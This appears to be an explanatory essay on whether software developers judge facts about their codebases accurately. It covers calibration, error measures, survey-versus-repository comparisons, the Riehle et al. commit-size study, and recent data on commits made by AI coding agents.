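# How well software developers know their own codebases, and how to measure the gap

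## What does it mean for developers to misjudge their own code?

Software developers in a study of programming habits estimated that they spent about half of their working time on testing, that is, on code whose only purpose is to check other code. In *Developer Testing in the IDE*, Beller, Gousios and colleagues (2019) recorded what developers actually did and found that testing took about a quarter of their time.

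Developers hold many beliefs like this one, and their tools keep records that can be used to check them. A program begins as text, which developers write in a programming language and store in files. A compiler, itself a program, translates the text into a form that a machine can run. The codebase is all of that text for one project. *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird, 2016) describes an operating system at Microsoft with about 400,000 files, more than 150 million lines and around 8,000 developers. An equal split would give each developer nearly 19,000 lines, and someone who knew only that share would still not know almost all of the codebase.

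A repository stores a codebase together with the dated history of every change to it, much like the version history of a shared document. Developers add to this history one commit at a time. A commit is a recorded set of changes, usually with its author's name and a short note on the reason. To see what a commit did, a developer runs a tool called diff, which compares the files before and after and lists the lines removed and added. Riehle, Kolassa and Salim (2014) explain in *Developer Belief vs. Reality* that diff shows an edited line as one removal plus one addition. The number of lines a commit changed therefore depends on how edited lines are counted.

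### Recall, general beliefs and forecasts

Developers can be wrong about their code in several quite different ways, and the records that would expose the error differ too.

Some questions test whether developers remember facts about their own past work, such as who wrote a certain function or how much time went on testing. The repository mostly settles authorship, since commits carry names, but it is little help with time, because reading code leaves no trace in it. Checking time requires telemetry, meaning automatic records of what people do in their tools. Beller and colleagues collected theirs through add-ons to the integrated development environment (IDE), the program in which developers write and run their code. The add-ons logged when a developer was reading or typing, and whether the open file held tests or program code. They did not log testing done by hand or on other machines.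 The developers' estimates were also not purely recall. They gave them when they registered a project, before recording began, so some of the gap between estimated and recorded time may reflect plans that fell through.

Developers also hold general beliefs about how software behaves, such as "More defects are found in more complex code" (a defect, or bug, is a fault that makes a program do the wrong thing). Devanbu and colleagues asked Microsoft staff to rate sixteen such claims from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), and this one averaged 4.0 among the 564 who replied. To count defects, researchers usually search the notes on commits for signs of a bug fix and tally the fixes in each file. In one of the Microsoft projects, the notes on bug fixes always began with "BUG:". Complexity is harder to measure. Devanbu and colleagues observe that the existing measures all rise and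 fall with file size, so they predict only that bigger files contain more bugs, and a developer who agrees with the claim presumably means more than that. Checking a general belief therefore requires comparing many files and allowing for their other differences, not just looking up a fact.

Forecasts are claims about work that has not happened yet, such as that a task will take two hours. A time sheet can show whether a forecast was right. The dates when the task opened and closed in the team's tracking system are a less reliable check, because a two-hour task may sit untouched over a weekend. Forecasts are unusual because the person who makes one often has some control over whether it comes true. A developer who promised two hours can skip the tests to finish on time, and the forecast will look accurate in the records.

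### Calibration, bias and noise

Writers on judgement use the word "calibration" in two senses, and it is easy to slide between them without noticing.

In the strict sense, people are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. Suppose a developer makes ten statements about a codebase and is 80 percent sure of each. On this small sample, the developer is calibrated if eight are true and overconfident if only five are. Good calibration doesn't guarantee useful predictions. If three in ten of a team's releases need an emergency repair, a colleague who puts the risk at 30 percent before every release will be perfectly calibrated in the long run, but those estimates won't help the team decide which release to hold back.

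In the loose sense, developers are calibrated if their estimates match measured values on average. A developer expects three tasks to take 2, 5 and 11 hours, and they take 3, 6 and 9. Both sets total 18 hours, so the developer is calibrated in this sense even though all three estimates were wrong. This sense of calibration doesn't require anyone to state how confident they are.

Most studies of developers use the loose sense, often without using the word. Beller and colleagues asked developers to estimate a share of their working time. Riehle and colleagues asked for numbers of lines, and their median respondent put the most common commit size in open-source software (software whose code anyone may read) at 20 lines, against a measured 1.5. Neither team reports how sure the respondents were, so these results do not establish overconfidence. A respondent who wrote "20" may have believed it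 firmly or may have been guessing wildly, and we would need a stated probability to know which. The Microsoft survey does not provide one either, since "strongly agree" is not a probability.

Developers' errors can be divided into bias and noise. Bias is the part of the error that goes in the same direction across people or questions. If four developers guess 5, 6, 6 and 7 hours for a repair that takes 10, their average guess is 6, so the group has a bias of 4 hours on the low side. Noise is the part of the error that scatters without a common direction. If the guesses were instead 4, 7, 13 and 16 hours, the average would be 10, and the group would have no bias but a lot of noise.

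The split can be made exact:

average squared error = bias² + variance

where the variance, the average squared distance of the guesses from their own mean, measures the noise. For the guesses that ran low, this gives 16.5 = 16 + 0.5. For the scattered ones it gives 22.5 = 0 + 22.5. By this yardstick the unbiased group did worse, even though it counts as calibrated in the loose sense. But a manager who averaged its guesses would have got the right answer, while averaging the low guesses would have left the manager 4 hours short.

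Noise also occurs within a single person's judgements, and professional training does not remove it. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study in which the psychologist Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical formula to each clinician's judgements and then applied it to new cases. The formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it was modelled on. It contained no medical knowledge beyond what the clinician's judgements had revealed, but it was more accurate because it always gave the same answer for the same profile.

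### Why expertise need not bring accuracy

Whether we should expect developers to be right about a codebase they work on every day depends on what that work teaches them.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which it fails, while Klein had studied fire commanders, who often made good decisions under pressure after considering only a single option. They mostly agreed, concluding that a person's intuition can be trusted when the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the person has had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. A nurse on a ward for newborns can learn to spot an infection before the blood test comes back, but a stock trader has much less to learn from, because the price already reflects any public information that would predict it. An environment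 can be regular without being certain, and Kahneman and Klein count bridge and poker as good places to acquire skill even though good players lose hands. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise in decisions emerges only under specifiable conditions.

Practice can improve even calibration in the strict sense, as weather forecasters show. The review *Calibration of Probabilities* (1981) found them quite well calibrated and noted that they typically had several years' experience of assessing probabilities. Kahneman and Klein mention, however, that forecasters do better with routine temperature and rain than with hail.

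Parts of programming meet both conditions about as well as any job could. A compiler rejects a malformed line within moments and usually reports where the error is. Tests are nearly as fast. Half of the test runs that Beller and colleagues recorded finished within half a second, and three quarters within about three seconds, although runs in Visual Studio were slower, with a median of nearly eleven seconds. But on average about 12 percent of a project's tests were "flaky", meaning that they passed on one run and failed on another with no change to the code. Developers also ran a test in only 8 percent of the sessions in which they could have, though some may have relied on tests that ran elsewhere. Still, programmers who want to learn which changes break a program can get feedback quickly and as often as they like.

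Ordinary work doesn't require developers to know the average size of their commits, though they could easily calculate it from the repository. They can therefore commit code for ten years without ever having to estimate how large their commits are. The same is true of the share of their week spent on testing. Defects do provide some feedback, but it may come months later and go to a different developer. Developers can compare a time estimate with the actual time once a task ends, but by then the task has often changed and the original estimate may not have been recorded.

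Developers fall back on memory. When Devanbu and colleagues asked respondents to rank the sources of their strongest opinions, personal experience almost always came first. It appeared in the rankings 1,033 times, against 257 for research papers. The researchers worry, reasonably, that people remember vivid events better than frequent ones. A developer who once lost a miserable day to a colleague's botched bug fix may conclude that bug fixes are dangerous, having never noticed the hundreds that caused no trouble.

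Kahneman and Klein call this patchiness "fractionated expertise" and consider it the rule in professional life. For example, an auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. A developer who can find the cause of a failing test in minutes but is wrong by a factor of ten about commit sizes would fit the pattern. Asking such developers how certain they feel doesn't show which of their judgments are reliable. On Kahneman and Klein's account, confidence depends largely on how consistent the available information is, and flimsy information can be very consistent. Their account may not fully apply here, since they were writing about intuition as recognition, such as a nurse's sense that an infant is ill, and estimating an average over thousands of commits is a different sort of task. Their conditions for intuitive expertise make it unsurprising that developers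 get such averages wrong, but don't predict whether the estimates will be too high or too low.

Programmers have known for half a century that they often misjudge which parts of their code are slow. In 1974 the computer scientist Donald Knuth published *Structured Programming with go to Statements*, now famous for its warning against "premature optimization", the habit of speeding up code before anyone knows that its speed matters. Skarupke (2025), in *Revisiting Knuth’s “Premature Optimization” Paper*, reprints the passage with the sentences that people tend to leave out. In them, Knuth says it is often a mistake to decide in advance which parts of a program are critical, because programmers who use measurement tools have universally found that "their intuitive guesses fail". He gives no count of guesses, so this is expert testimony rather than measured data. The guesses probably fail for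 lack of feedback. Running time is fairly regular, but a programmer who watches a program run sees only the result and the total wait, not which lines used up the time. After seven years with measurement tools, Knuth wanted every compiler to report automatically which parts of a program took the most time, unless the programmer had switched the report off.

The regularities that developers rely on can also change. Knuth calculated that a small rewrite of a search loop would make it about 12 percent faster on a collection of twenty items. Skarupke timed the same rewrite on modern machines and measured a gain of 7 percent on large collections. On small ones, the difference was within the margin of error, and the rewritten loop was, if anything, slower. Skarupke's best guess is that current processors carry out several instructions at once, so an extra instruction often adds no time, whereas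 in 1974 a programmer could perhaps still estimate speed by counting instructions.

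## How can survey answers be compared with measured data?

Skarupke could check Knuth's figure of 12 percent by timing the same loop, because both men meant the same thing by "faster". Survey answers are seldom so easy to compare with a measurement. A developer who says that commits are usually about 20 lines may or may not be counting blank lines, and may be thinking of last week or a whole career. Before calling the answer wrong, researchers have to check that the survey question and the measured data refer to the same thing.

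Researchers have published plenty of advice on surveying developers. *An Empirically Evaluated Checklist for Surveys in Software Engineering* (2019) identifies three main guidelines for the whole process and a series of further studies on single stages of it. In *Lessons Learnt in Conducting Survey Research* (2017), Torchiano, Méndez Fernández and colleagues draw eight lessons from their own work and warn that surveys look trivial to run but have several pitfalls. Comparing survey answers with records requires all of that advice and some additional steps.

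### From the question to the measured value

Comparing survey answers with measured data starts with defining the target quantity, the exact thing the question asks about, including its unit, population and period. "How big are your commits?" doesn't specify any of these. A more precise question, which can be answered from repository data, is "What was the median number of lines changed per commit in your main project in 2025, counting comments but not blank lines?"

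Small differences in what a survey asks people to estimate can change their answers a great deal. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about their gains from AI tools. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast. When METR asked instead how much more valuable their work had become, the medians fell to between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Both kinds of answer could be true. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart much faster than usual but add little value because the project hardly needed the chart.

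The question then has to ask for exactly that quantity. Wagner, Mendez and colleagues (2019), in *Challenges in Survey Research*, separate questions about opinions from questions about facts. Replies to "Automated tests are more effective than manual tests" show only how many people hold that opinion, but records might confirm or contradict a reply about whether automated tests found more defects than manual ones in the respondent's last project. Technical words can also confuse respondents. Riehle and colleagues used pictures instead of statistical terms to ask for estimates of the mean and the most common commit size. They also tested the questions beforehand.

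Wording can affect survey answers even when the questions are carefully written. METR designed two of its questions about value to produce roughly equivalent answers. One asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, and the other asked what fraction of the work's value would have remained without it. The answers differed noticeably. A study that asks only one such question will count some of the effect of its wording as respondent error.

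Respondents should answer before they can look up the figure. A single command counts the commits in a repository, and someone who runs it is no longer estimating. Respondents must give forecasts before the work begins. Researchers should also withhold their own measurements until they have every answer. In *Mind the Gap*, Beller, Orgovan and colleagues (2020) had 81 Microsoft developers rate their own productivity each day for five weeks, and sent them personal reports on their recorded activity a week after the study period ended.

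Extracting the measured value means turning the definition into a calculation, and this usually forces some awkward choices. Commit size is one example, since diff cannot tell an edited line from an unrelated removal and addition. Suppose it lists *a* added and *r* removed lines in one place. If there were no edits, the developer changed *a* + *r* lines. If there were as many edits as possible, the number is the larger of *a* and *r*. Riehle and colleagues took the midpoint:

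size = (max(*a*, *r*) + *a* + *r*) / 2

A commit that adds one line and removes one line therefore counts as 1.5 lines, which is why the most common commit size in their data can be a fraction, even though real commits change whole numbers of lines.

Finally, researchers must match each respondent's answer to the right records. Developers may commit under several email addresses, move between projects, or join halfway through the year that the question covers. The Microsoft team linked each developer's desktop and notebook computers, and combined their records only for the days that developer took part. If a study skips this step, a correct answer about one project may look wrong because it is compared with records from another.

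### Measuring the error

With an estimate and a measured value for the same quantity, we can express the error in at least three ways:

signed error = estimate − measured value

relative error = (estimate − measured value) / measured value

log ratio = log(estimate / measured value)

The signed error keeps the original unit, so it is easy to read, but large quantities dominate its average. An error of 20 lines is trivial for a 2,000-line commit but enormous for a 2-line commit.

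Dividing the error by the measured value solves that problem but makes overestimates look worse than comparable underestimates. Sizes and durations cannot be negative, so the relative error of an underestimate can never exceed 1, while that of an overestimate has no limit. In Riehle and colleagues' results, the answer for the most common open-source commit size was 20 lines against a measured 1.5, a relative error of 12.33. The median answer for the mean commit size was 50 lines against a measured 465.7, a relative error of only 0.89. The first relative error is nearly fourteen times the second, but the mistakes were of roughly similar size, since the first answer was about 13 times too high and the second about 9 times too low.

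Average relative error therefore favours people who guess low. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) gives the extreme case, in which a forecaster who always predicts zero scores exactly 100 percent and beats anyone whose errors average more. The measure can also become extremely large when the true value is close to zero. In the expert judgements analysed in *Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023), the worst expert's average relative error was more than one million.

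Researchers who study how much work software projects take have long argued about this. *Analyzing the Relationship between Project Productivity and Environment Factors* (2017) uses balanced alternatives, one of which divides the size of the error by the estimate or the actual value, whichever is smaller. For Riehle and colleagues' two answers, this gives 12.3 and 8.3, which is a much fairer comparison but no longer shows which answer was too high.

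The log ratio gives overestimates and underestimates by the same factor scores of equal size and opposite sign. With logarithms to base 10, an exact answer scores 0, an answer ten times too high scores +1, and one ten times too low scores −1. The two answers about commits score +1.12 and −0.97. Averaging log ratios and converting back gives the geometric mean of the ratios, in which a doubling and a halving cancel out. The main drawback of the log ratio is that zero has no logarithm, so researchers who ask how often a file changed have to treat unchanged files separately.

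Whichever measure researchers choose, they must decide whether to judge the group's typical answer or the typical person's error, and the two can differ widely. Riehle and colleagues also asked for the size that 90 percent of commits stay below. The median answer was 200 lines and the measured value was 261, and they concluded that respondents had predicted this figure reasonably well. But they also calculated each respondent's error, and the median was 211 lines, which means that half of the respondents answered either 50 lines or fewer, or at least 472. Few respondents could have given a useful figure on their own, and the group's median was close because their errors went in both directions.

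An average can also hide errors that depend on the size of the thing estimated. To find these, we need estimates of several quantities of different sizes, and we fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log(estimate) = intercept + slope × log(measured value)

A slope of 1 means that estimates rise in proportion to the measured values, even if every estimate is double the measured value. A slope of 0 means that people give much the same answer whatever the measured value is. A slope between 0 and 1 means that estimation is regressive, with answers bunched toward the middle.

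### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer estimates how many commits changed each of four files last year, and the repository supplies the true counts.

| Measured value | Estimate | Signed error | Relative error | Ratio | Log ratio (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | +4 | +200% | 3.00 | +0.48 |
| 10 | 14 | +4 | +40% | 1.40 | +0.15 |
| 50 | 33 | −17 | −34% | 0.66 | −0.18 |
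| 250 | 77 | −173 | −69% | 0.31 | −0.51 |

For the same four answers, three measures of error give different results. The average signed error is −45.5 commits, so the developer seems to guess too low. The average relative error is +34 percent, so the developer seems to guess too high. The average log ratio is −0.02, or a ratio of about 0.96, which suggests almost no bias.

The slope is more informative. The measured values rise fivefold from each file to the next, while the estimates rise only about 2.3 times, which gives a slope of about 0.53. The fitted line crosses the line of perfect estimates at about 21 commits, so the developer overestimates the number of commits for files below that point and underestimates it for files above. Multiplying all the estimates by the same number therefore would not correct them.

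The typical error is also larger than 0.96 suggests. If we average the absolute values of the log ratios, the answers are typically too high or too low by a factor of about 2.1.

Four answers are far too few to draw any conclusion about a real person. We also can't tell from the slope alone why it is below 1, because random errors in the measured values are enough to lower it.

### Ranges and margins of error

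In some studies, estimators give a prediction interval, a range that they say will contain the outcome with a stated probability. The hit rate is the share of these intervals that do contain the outcome. Developers who give 90 percent intervals should have a hit rate of about 90 percent, and a much lower rate would show overconfidence. A reliable hit rate requires many intervals, because even a perfectly calibrated developer who gives ten 90 percent intervals has about a 7 percent chance of seven or fewer hits. The width of the intervals also matters, because anyone can achieve a hit rate of 100 percent by giving extremely wide intervals.

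Errors in the answers and errors in the records both make the result uncertain, and a study should report the uncertainty from each. For the answers, Wagner and colleagues recommend bootstrapping. A computer draws respondents at random, allowing repeats, until it has a sample as large as the original. It recalculates the result, repeats the process perhaps a thousand times, and reports the range that contains most of the results. If each person has answered several questions, the computer should draw people with all their answers rather than single answers, because one person's errors tend to be similar.

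The simplest way to check the records is to repeat the calculation under other reasonable definitions. If we count a one-line edit as 1 line or 2 instead of 1.5, an answer of 20 is still between 10 and 20 times too high, so the choice of formula cannot explain the error by Riehle and colleagues' respondents. If answers and records differed by only a third, the choice of formula could easily explain the difference.

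### What can go wrong

A large gap between survey answers and measured data may only mean that the question and the measure concern different things. A developer who is asked how long code lasts may think of a whole feature, while the repository data gives the lifetime of single lines. In the Microsoft study of daily ratings, time spent coding explained 7 percent of the variation in how productive developers felt. This does not show that developers misjudge their productivity, because the telemetry missed work away from the screen and could not distinguish an hour on a hard problem from an hour on an easy one.

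Survey results also depend on who answers. *Survey Research in Software Engineering* (2017) describes low response rates as a common problem for any survey. In pilots for a study of developers' happiness, some of Wagner's co-authors got replies from only 2 to 4 percent of the people they emailed, so they planned to send 33,200 emails to get 664 answers. METR's response rate by email was about 2 percent. The Microsoft team invited 1,066 developers, and 81 took part.

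Wagner and colleagues offer a formula for how many answers are enough:

*n* = *N* / (1 + *N* × *e*²)

Here *N* is the number of people in the population and *e* is the margin of error. For an estimated 23 million developers worldwide and a margin of 5 percentage points, the formula gives a sample of 400. The result would be almost the same for any large population. It matters much more whether chance alone decides who replies. If people with strong views on a topic are keener to answer, 4,000 answers will be skewed in the same way as 400. Riehle and colleagues put their sampling error at about 11.5 percentage points for 73 respondents. That figure covers only chance variation, not any bias from finding respondents mostly through mailing lists and social media.

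Wagner and colleagues suggest comparing the respondents' roles and experience with those in large surveys of developers. Researchers who invite named individuals can also calculate the response rate, which is impossible if anyone with the link can reply. Neither check proves that people who didn't respond would have given similar answers. METR's own employees were much more likely to respond than strangers were, and they reported smaller gains in value than any other group, so the mix of respondents affected the overall figure.

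Some survey answers may be written by AI rather than by the participant. In *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, de Souza Santos, Santos and colleagues (2025) identified 49 answers that they judged to be false or written by AI. The answers came from two surveys that recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays participants. The researchers first became suspicious because strangers in different countries told nearly the same story in nearly the same order. An automatic detector classed 38 of the answers as entirely AI-generated and 4 as partly so, but did not flag the other 7. The researchers had long written answers to examine. Such answers would be much harder to detect in a survey that collects only numbers, since "20 lines" looks the same whether a person or an AI wrote it.

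Respondents may also lack any basis for the judgement. Riehle and colleagues asked about all open-source software and then about all closed-source software, and nobody has worked on more than a small fraction of either. A respondent could know one project perfectly and still get both answers wrong. The researchers did tell respondents to assume that projects are alike in this respect, and if they are, knowing one's own project should have been enough. Their data mostly support this assumption, although all their closed-source projects came from one company, SAP. I would still put less weight on errors about "all software" than on errors about a respondent's own work.

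Agreement scales cause a different problem, because the answers have no numerical counterpart in the records. Shrikanth and Menzies (2019), in *Assessing Developer Beliefs*, took eight beliefs about defects from another team's survey of 395 practitioners and tested them on 46 open-source projects. In that survey, 52 percent agreed that recently created files tend to be buggy. For the projects, the researchers calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two quantities rise and fall together. No correlation corresponds to 52 percent agreement, because the percentage measures how many people hold a belief, not how strong they think the effect is. Shrikanth and Menzies therefore compared rankings, checking whether the most popular beliefs also had the highest correlations. This is a reasonable use of the data, but it cannot measure how wrong anyone was.

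The records have errors too. Shrikanth and Menzies counted a commit as a bug fix if its message contained any of a long list of word stems, including "minor", "better" and "memory". A commit with the message "better wording on the help page" would count. This method classed an average of 30 percent of commits as bug fixes, and some of them surely fixed no bugs. Telemetry can also mislabel work. The Microsoft team classed all time in the text editor Emacs as coding, although some people also read their email in it. The team believed this was rare at Microsoft.

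Coding agents, AI programs that carry out whole programming tasks such as editing files and running tests, have made it harder to tell from a repository who wrote the code. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report traces of agents in 15 to 19 percent of GitHub projects as of October 2025. More than 40 percent of the projects with such traces had none in their commits. Some developers commit the agent's work themselves, and others instruct the agent not to sign it. A commit under a developer's name may therefore contain code that the developer didn't write. Robbes and colleagues advise anyone studying human work to detect and exclude agent activity, but their figures suggest this will be only partly possible.

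Exclusion rules can also distort the results. Researchers often drop answers that look like misunderstandings, and the least accurate answers are the most likely to look that way. If the invented study above dropped every estimate more than three times too high or too low, it would lose the estimate of 77 for the file that changed 250 times. The typical error would shrink from a factor of 2.1 to 1.9, and the average ratio would rise from 0.96 to 1.40, so a developer with almost no overall bias would appear to guess 40 percent too high.

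It is safer to exclude respondents for reasons that do not depend on the measured value, and to also report the results without the exclusions. METR gave respondents points for answers that were impossible or contradicted each other, and removed the 10 out of 359 who had more than five. It then varied the cut-off and found that most of its main results held, though the median gain in speed could shift. The rules were not entirely neutral, because respondents also got points for saying that AI had helped them less in 2026 than in 2025, which is unusual but might be true.

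### Comparing the designs

The design that takes the least work compares one survey with one archive. Riehle and colleagues compared their 73 answers with more than 8.7 million commits, so many that chance hardly affects the measured value. This design works well for finding a bias shared by a whole group. But because every answer is compared with the same measured value, the design cannot show whether developers with larger commits give larger estimates. The survey and the archive may also describe different people. Shrikanth and Menzies tested their respondents' beliefs on 46 GitHub projects rather than on the respondents' own projects, and a belief could be true at the respondents' companies but false in those 46 projects.

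Paired designs collect a survey answer and a measured value for each person, so researchers can calculate individual errors, separate bias from noise, and fit a slope across people. Several answers per person are better still, because they can reveal that some people habitually give higher ratings than others. When the Microsoft team used only telemetry to explain developers' daily productivity ratings, they accounted for 9 percent of the variation. Allowing each developer a personal starting level raised this to 34 percent, so much of the variation came from these habitual differences. Paired designs require people to agree to be monitored, and those who agree may be unusual.

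Neither design can check a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If a developer says that an AI tool halved the time for a task, the records show how long the task took with the tool but not how long it would have taken without it. A randomised experiment can provide the missing comparison. Developers forecast the tool's effect, researchers randomly assign each task to be done with or without it, and the difference between the average times is the measured effect. Since nobody does the same task both ways under the same conditions, the experiment can measure the average effect but not the error in a developer's estimate for a single task. It is also expensive. METR knew of only one study that had collected survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure. In that study, METR's own trial of early 2025, developers overestimated AI's effect on their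 working time by about 40 percentage points.

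## Do developers know how large code changes are?

People who build programming tools have to guess how much code a commit changes, for example when deciding how much of the screen to use for displaying the changes. To check such guesses, Riehle and colleagues surveyed developers in early 2010 and compared the 73 complete answers with measurements from repositories.

The survey asked for the mode, mean and 90th percentile of commit size, once for all open-source software and once for all closed-source software. For ten hypothetical commits of 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20, 60 and 899 lines, the mode, or most common size, is 1 line and the mean is 100 lines. The 90th percentile is 60 lines, because nine of the ten commits are no larger than that.

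The researchers' open-source data came from a March 2008 copy of the database behind Ohloh, a website that tracked open-source projects. The copy held 8,705,118 commits from 11,143 projects, including an estimated 30 percent of all open-source projects then active. Their closed-source data came from SAP and covered 56,840 commits to the company's core virtual machine and libraries, made when that code was 10 to 19 years old, and 23,271 commits to 122 research projects in their first three years.

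They counted lines of code and comments but not blank lines. For each group of neighbouring changes listed by diff, they took the midpoint between its smallest and largest possible size, then added up the midpoints. Hofmann and Riehle (2009), in *Estimating commit sizes efficiently*, had found that simple rules outperformed slower algorithms that analyse the text of the lines.

| | Median belief (lines) | Measured value (lines) | Error as a ratio |
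|---|---|---|---|
| Open source, mode | 20 | 1.5 | 13.3 times too high |
| Open source, mean | 50 | 465.7 | 9.3 times too low |
| Open source, 90th percentile | 200 | 261 | 1.3 times too low |
| Closed source, mode | 50 | 3 | 16.7 times too high |
| Closed source, mean | 80 | 942 | 11.8 times too low |
| Closed source, 90th percentile | 200 | 461.5 | 2.3 times too low |

Respondents overestimated the smallest quantity, the mode, and underestimated the largest, the mean, as in regressive estimation. The two errors are similar in size when expressed as ratios, but the relative errors that Riehle and colleagues reported make the error for the mean look minor.

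Judging by these answers, the typical respondent thought that most commits change a few dozen lines and that few change many more or many fewer. In fact, one-line changes are the most common, commits become steadily rarer as they get larger, and a small number are enormous.

### How the mean can exceed the 90th percentile

In both sets of measurements the mean is about twice the 90th percentile, so well over 90 percent of commits are smaller than average. Likewise, nine of the ten invented commits have 60 lines or fewer, but the mean of all ten is 100 lines because the 899-line commit alone adds almost 90.

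*A Model of the Commit Size Distribution of Open Source* (Kolassa, Riehle and Salim, 2014) also reports that half of the Ohloh commits have 16 lines or fewer, and 95 percent have 604.5 or fewer. Even if every commit were as large as these limits allow, the smaller 95 percent would contribute only about 143 lines to the mean of 465.7. The largest 5 percent must contribute the other 323, so they contain at least 69 percent of all the changed lines and average more than 6,400 lines each.

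*The Commit Size Distribution of Open Source Software* (Arafat and Riehle, 2009), an earlier analysis of the Ohloh data, covered 8.3 million commits. The largest changed 7,881,674 lines, which alone raised the mean commit size by nearly one line. Arafat and Riehle suggest that developers produce such large commits when they copy in an existing library, upload a whole project for the first time or merge two repositories.

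Commit sizes may not have a stable mean. Kolassa and colleagues fitted them with a generalized Pareto distribution, whose "shape" parameter controls how slowly values become rarer as they get larger. If the shape is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite mean, and the average of a sample tends to keep rising as the sample grows. The fitted shape was about 1.6 for small, medium and large projects. However, they checked the fit only up to the 95th percentile, and in Arafat and Riehle's data, commits above 10,000 lines become rarer with size quickly enough for a mean to exist.

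Developers asked about the average commit may well not be thinking of imported libraries. Brindescu, Codoban and colleagues (2014), in *How Do Centralized and Distributed Version Control Systems Impact Software Changes?*, tried to measure only the changes that programmers make by hand, so they discarded merges, commits that only added, deleted or renamed files, and commits that only updated copyright notices or documentation. In their repositories that used Git, now the standard system for storing code history, 111,725 commits changed about 50 million lines, or roughly 450 lines per commit. After filtering, they report a mean of 27 lines.

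The survey's answer of 50 lines is too high compared with that figure, rather than nine times too low. The filter is arguably too strict, since writing a new file is ordinary programming. Some of the drop may also come from averaging by author. Even so, respondents who underestimated the mean may have judged everyday commits reasonably well and left out the very large ones.

### Objections to the survey

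The answer for the mode has a similar problem. Respondents said 20 lines, close to the measured median of 16. Anyone who took "most frequent commit size" to mean the size of an ordinary commit would have been nearly right. Riehle and colleagues considered whether respondents had confused mode, mean and median, and replied that the survey used pictures instead of those words.

Another survey question suggests that the pictures did not fully work. Respondents chose among three curves for the distribution of commit sizes: a bell curve, a curve skewed toward large commits, and a power law, which is highest at the smallest size and falls from there. For open source, 59 percent correctly chose the power law. Yet at least half of the respondents put the mode at 20 lines or more, so at least seven of the 73 must have given both answers, which contradict each other. The survey had no question about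 the median, so we cannot tell how many others were estimating it instead of the mode.

The counting formula, which produces the odd figure of 1.5 lines, is a less serious concern, because Arafat and Riehle ignored comments and used a different formula but also found that the smallest commits were the most common. One-line commits made up 12.1 percent of their total, two-line commits 9.0 percent and three-line commits 5.4 percent. Their fitted curve implies that only about 1 percent of commits have exactly 20 lines.

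The survey had only 73 respondents, so it could have missed developers who knew better. Riehle and colleagues answer that, even allowing for sampling error, at least 65 percent of developers would be wrong about the open-source mode by 8.5 lines or more. This assumes a random sample, which the respondents weren't. Still, three quarters of them put the open-source mode at 10 lines or more, so the sample would have to be very unusual for most developers to know the right answer.

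Some respondents may have already seen the measured sizes. Arafat and Riehle had published them in 2009, and Riehle also wrote about them on his blog, in *The dominance of small code contributions*, where he invited readers to guess the most common size. The survey team recruited partly through blogs. Any respondents who had seen the results would have made the group look better informed than developers in general.

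Another objection is that the survey asked about all software rather than the respondent's own projects. This matters less if projects are similar, and Kolassa and colleagues found that they are, at least when grouped by number of developers. The largest difference between projects with at most 5 developers and those with 48 or more was in the share of commits under 13 lines, which differed by about 6 percentage points. Individual projects may differ more than these groups do.

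Respondents generally expected closed-source commits to be larger than open-source ones, and they were right about the direction, at least for one company, SAP. Its commits were twice as large by mode and mean, and 1.8 times as large at the 90th percentile. The two distributions do have the same general shape, but Riehle and colleagues may have been too harsh in writing that respondents expected a difference that does not appear in the data.

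### Commit sizes since 2008

Since Riehle and colleagues took their measurements, some developers have started having AI agents write their commits. For *Agent or Human?* (2026), Horikawa, Li and colleagues collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 open-source repositories in three periods, the last from June 2025 to August 2026. They identified agents by their accounts or by the signature that Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, adds to commit messages. The table adds the 2008 figures for comparison. The newer means are the total number of changed lines divided by the number of commits.

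| Commits | Median (lines) | Mean (lines) |
|---|---|---|
| Ohloh, up to March 2008 | 16 | 466 |
| Human, 2020–21 | 16 | 685 |
| Human, 2023–24 | 16 | 621 |
| Human, 2025–26 | 21 | 720 |
| Claude Code, 2025–26 | 60 | 635 |
| GitHub Copilot, 2025–26 | 26 | 796 |

The median for human commits was the same in 2020–21 and 2023–24 as in 2008. The exact match is partly luck, since Horikawa and colleagues chose active, popular projects, left out merges and counted lines differently, but there is no sign that typical commits became much larger or smaller. That is mildly surprising, because Brindescu and colleagues found that commits in Git were 32 percent smaller than in SVN, an older system that keeps the history on a central server. But projects that switched from SVN to Git showed no significant change in commit size.

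The old measurements therefore still describe human commits in established projects fairly well. If a developer guessed today that the mean was 50 lines, the guess would be too low by a factor of about 14. The newer medians cannot show whether one-line commits are still the most common.

The rise to 21 lines in 2025–26 may come from AI agents rather than from people making larger commits. Horikawa and colleagues count a commit as human if it carries no recognised sign of AI, so their human commits probably include some by agents. In *Agentic Very Much!*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) found a much sharper rise in projects created after August 2025, where the median "human" commit added 29 lines, compared with 10 in older projects. They consider such a jump implausible for people and suspect that many of these commits are unlabelled work by agents.

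Commits by agents are typically larger than those by people. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026), a study of older projects, found that the median AI-assisted commit added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median human commit. Commits that added only one to five lines were 36 percent less common with AI. As agents do more of the work, the most common commit size may increase. Agents have had little effect on the overall figures in the repositories that Horikawa and colleagues studied, where agents signed only about 6 percent of recent commits, but those repositories all date from before April 2020. Among the newer projects in *Agentic Very Much!* that had traces of agents in their files, about 41 percent had detectable AI assistance in more than a fifth of their commits.

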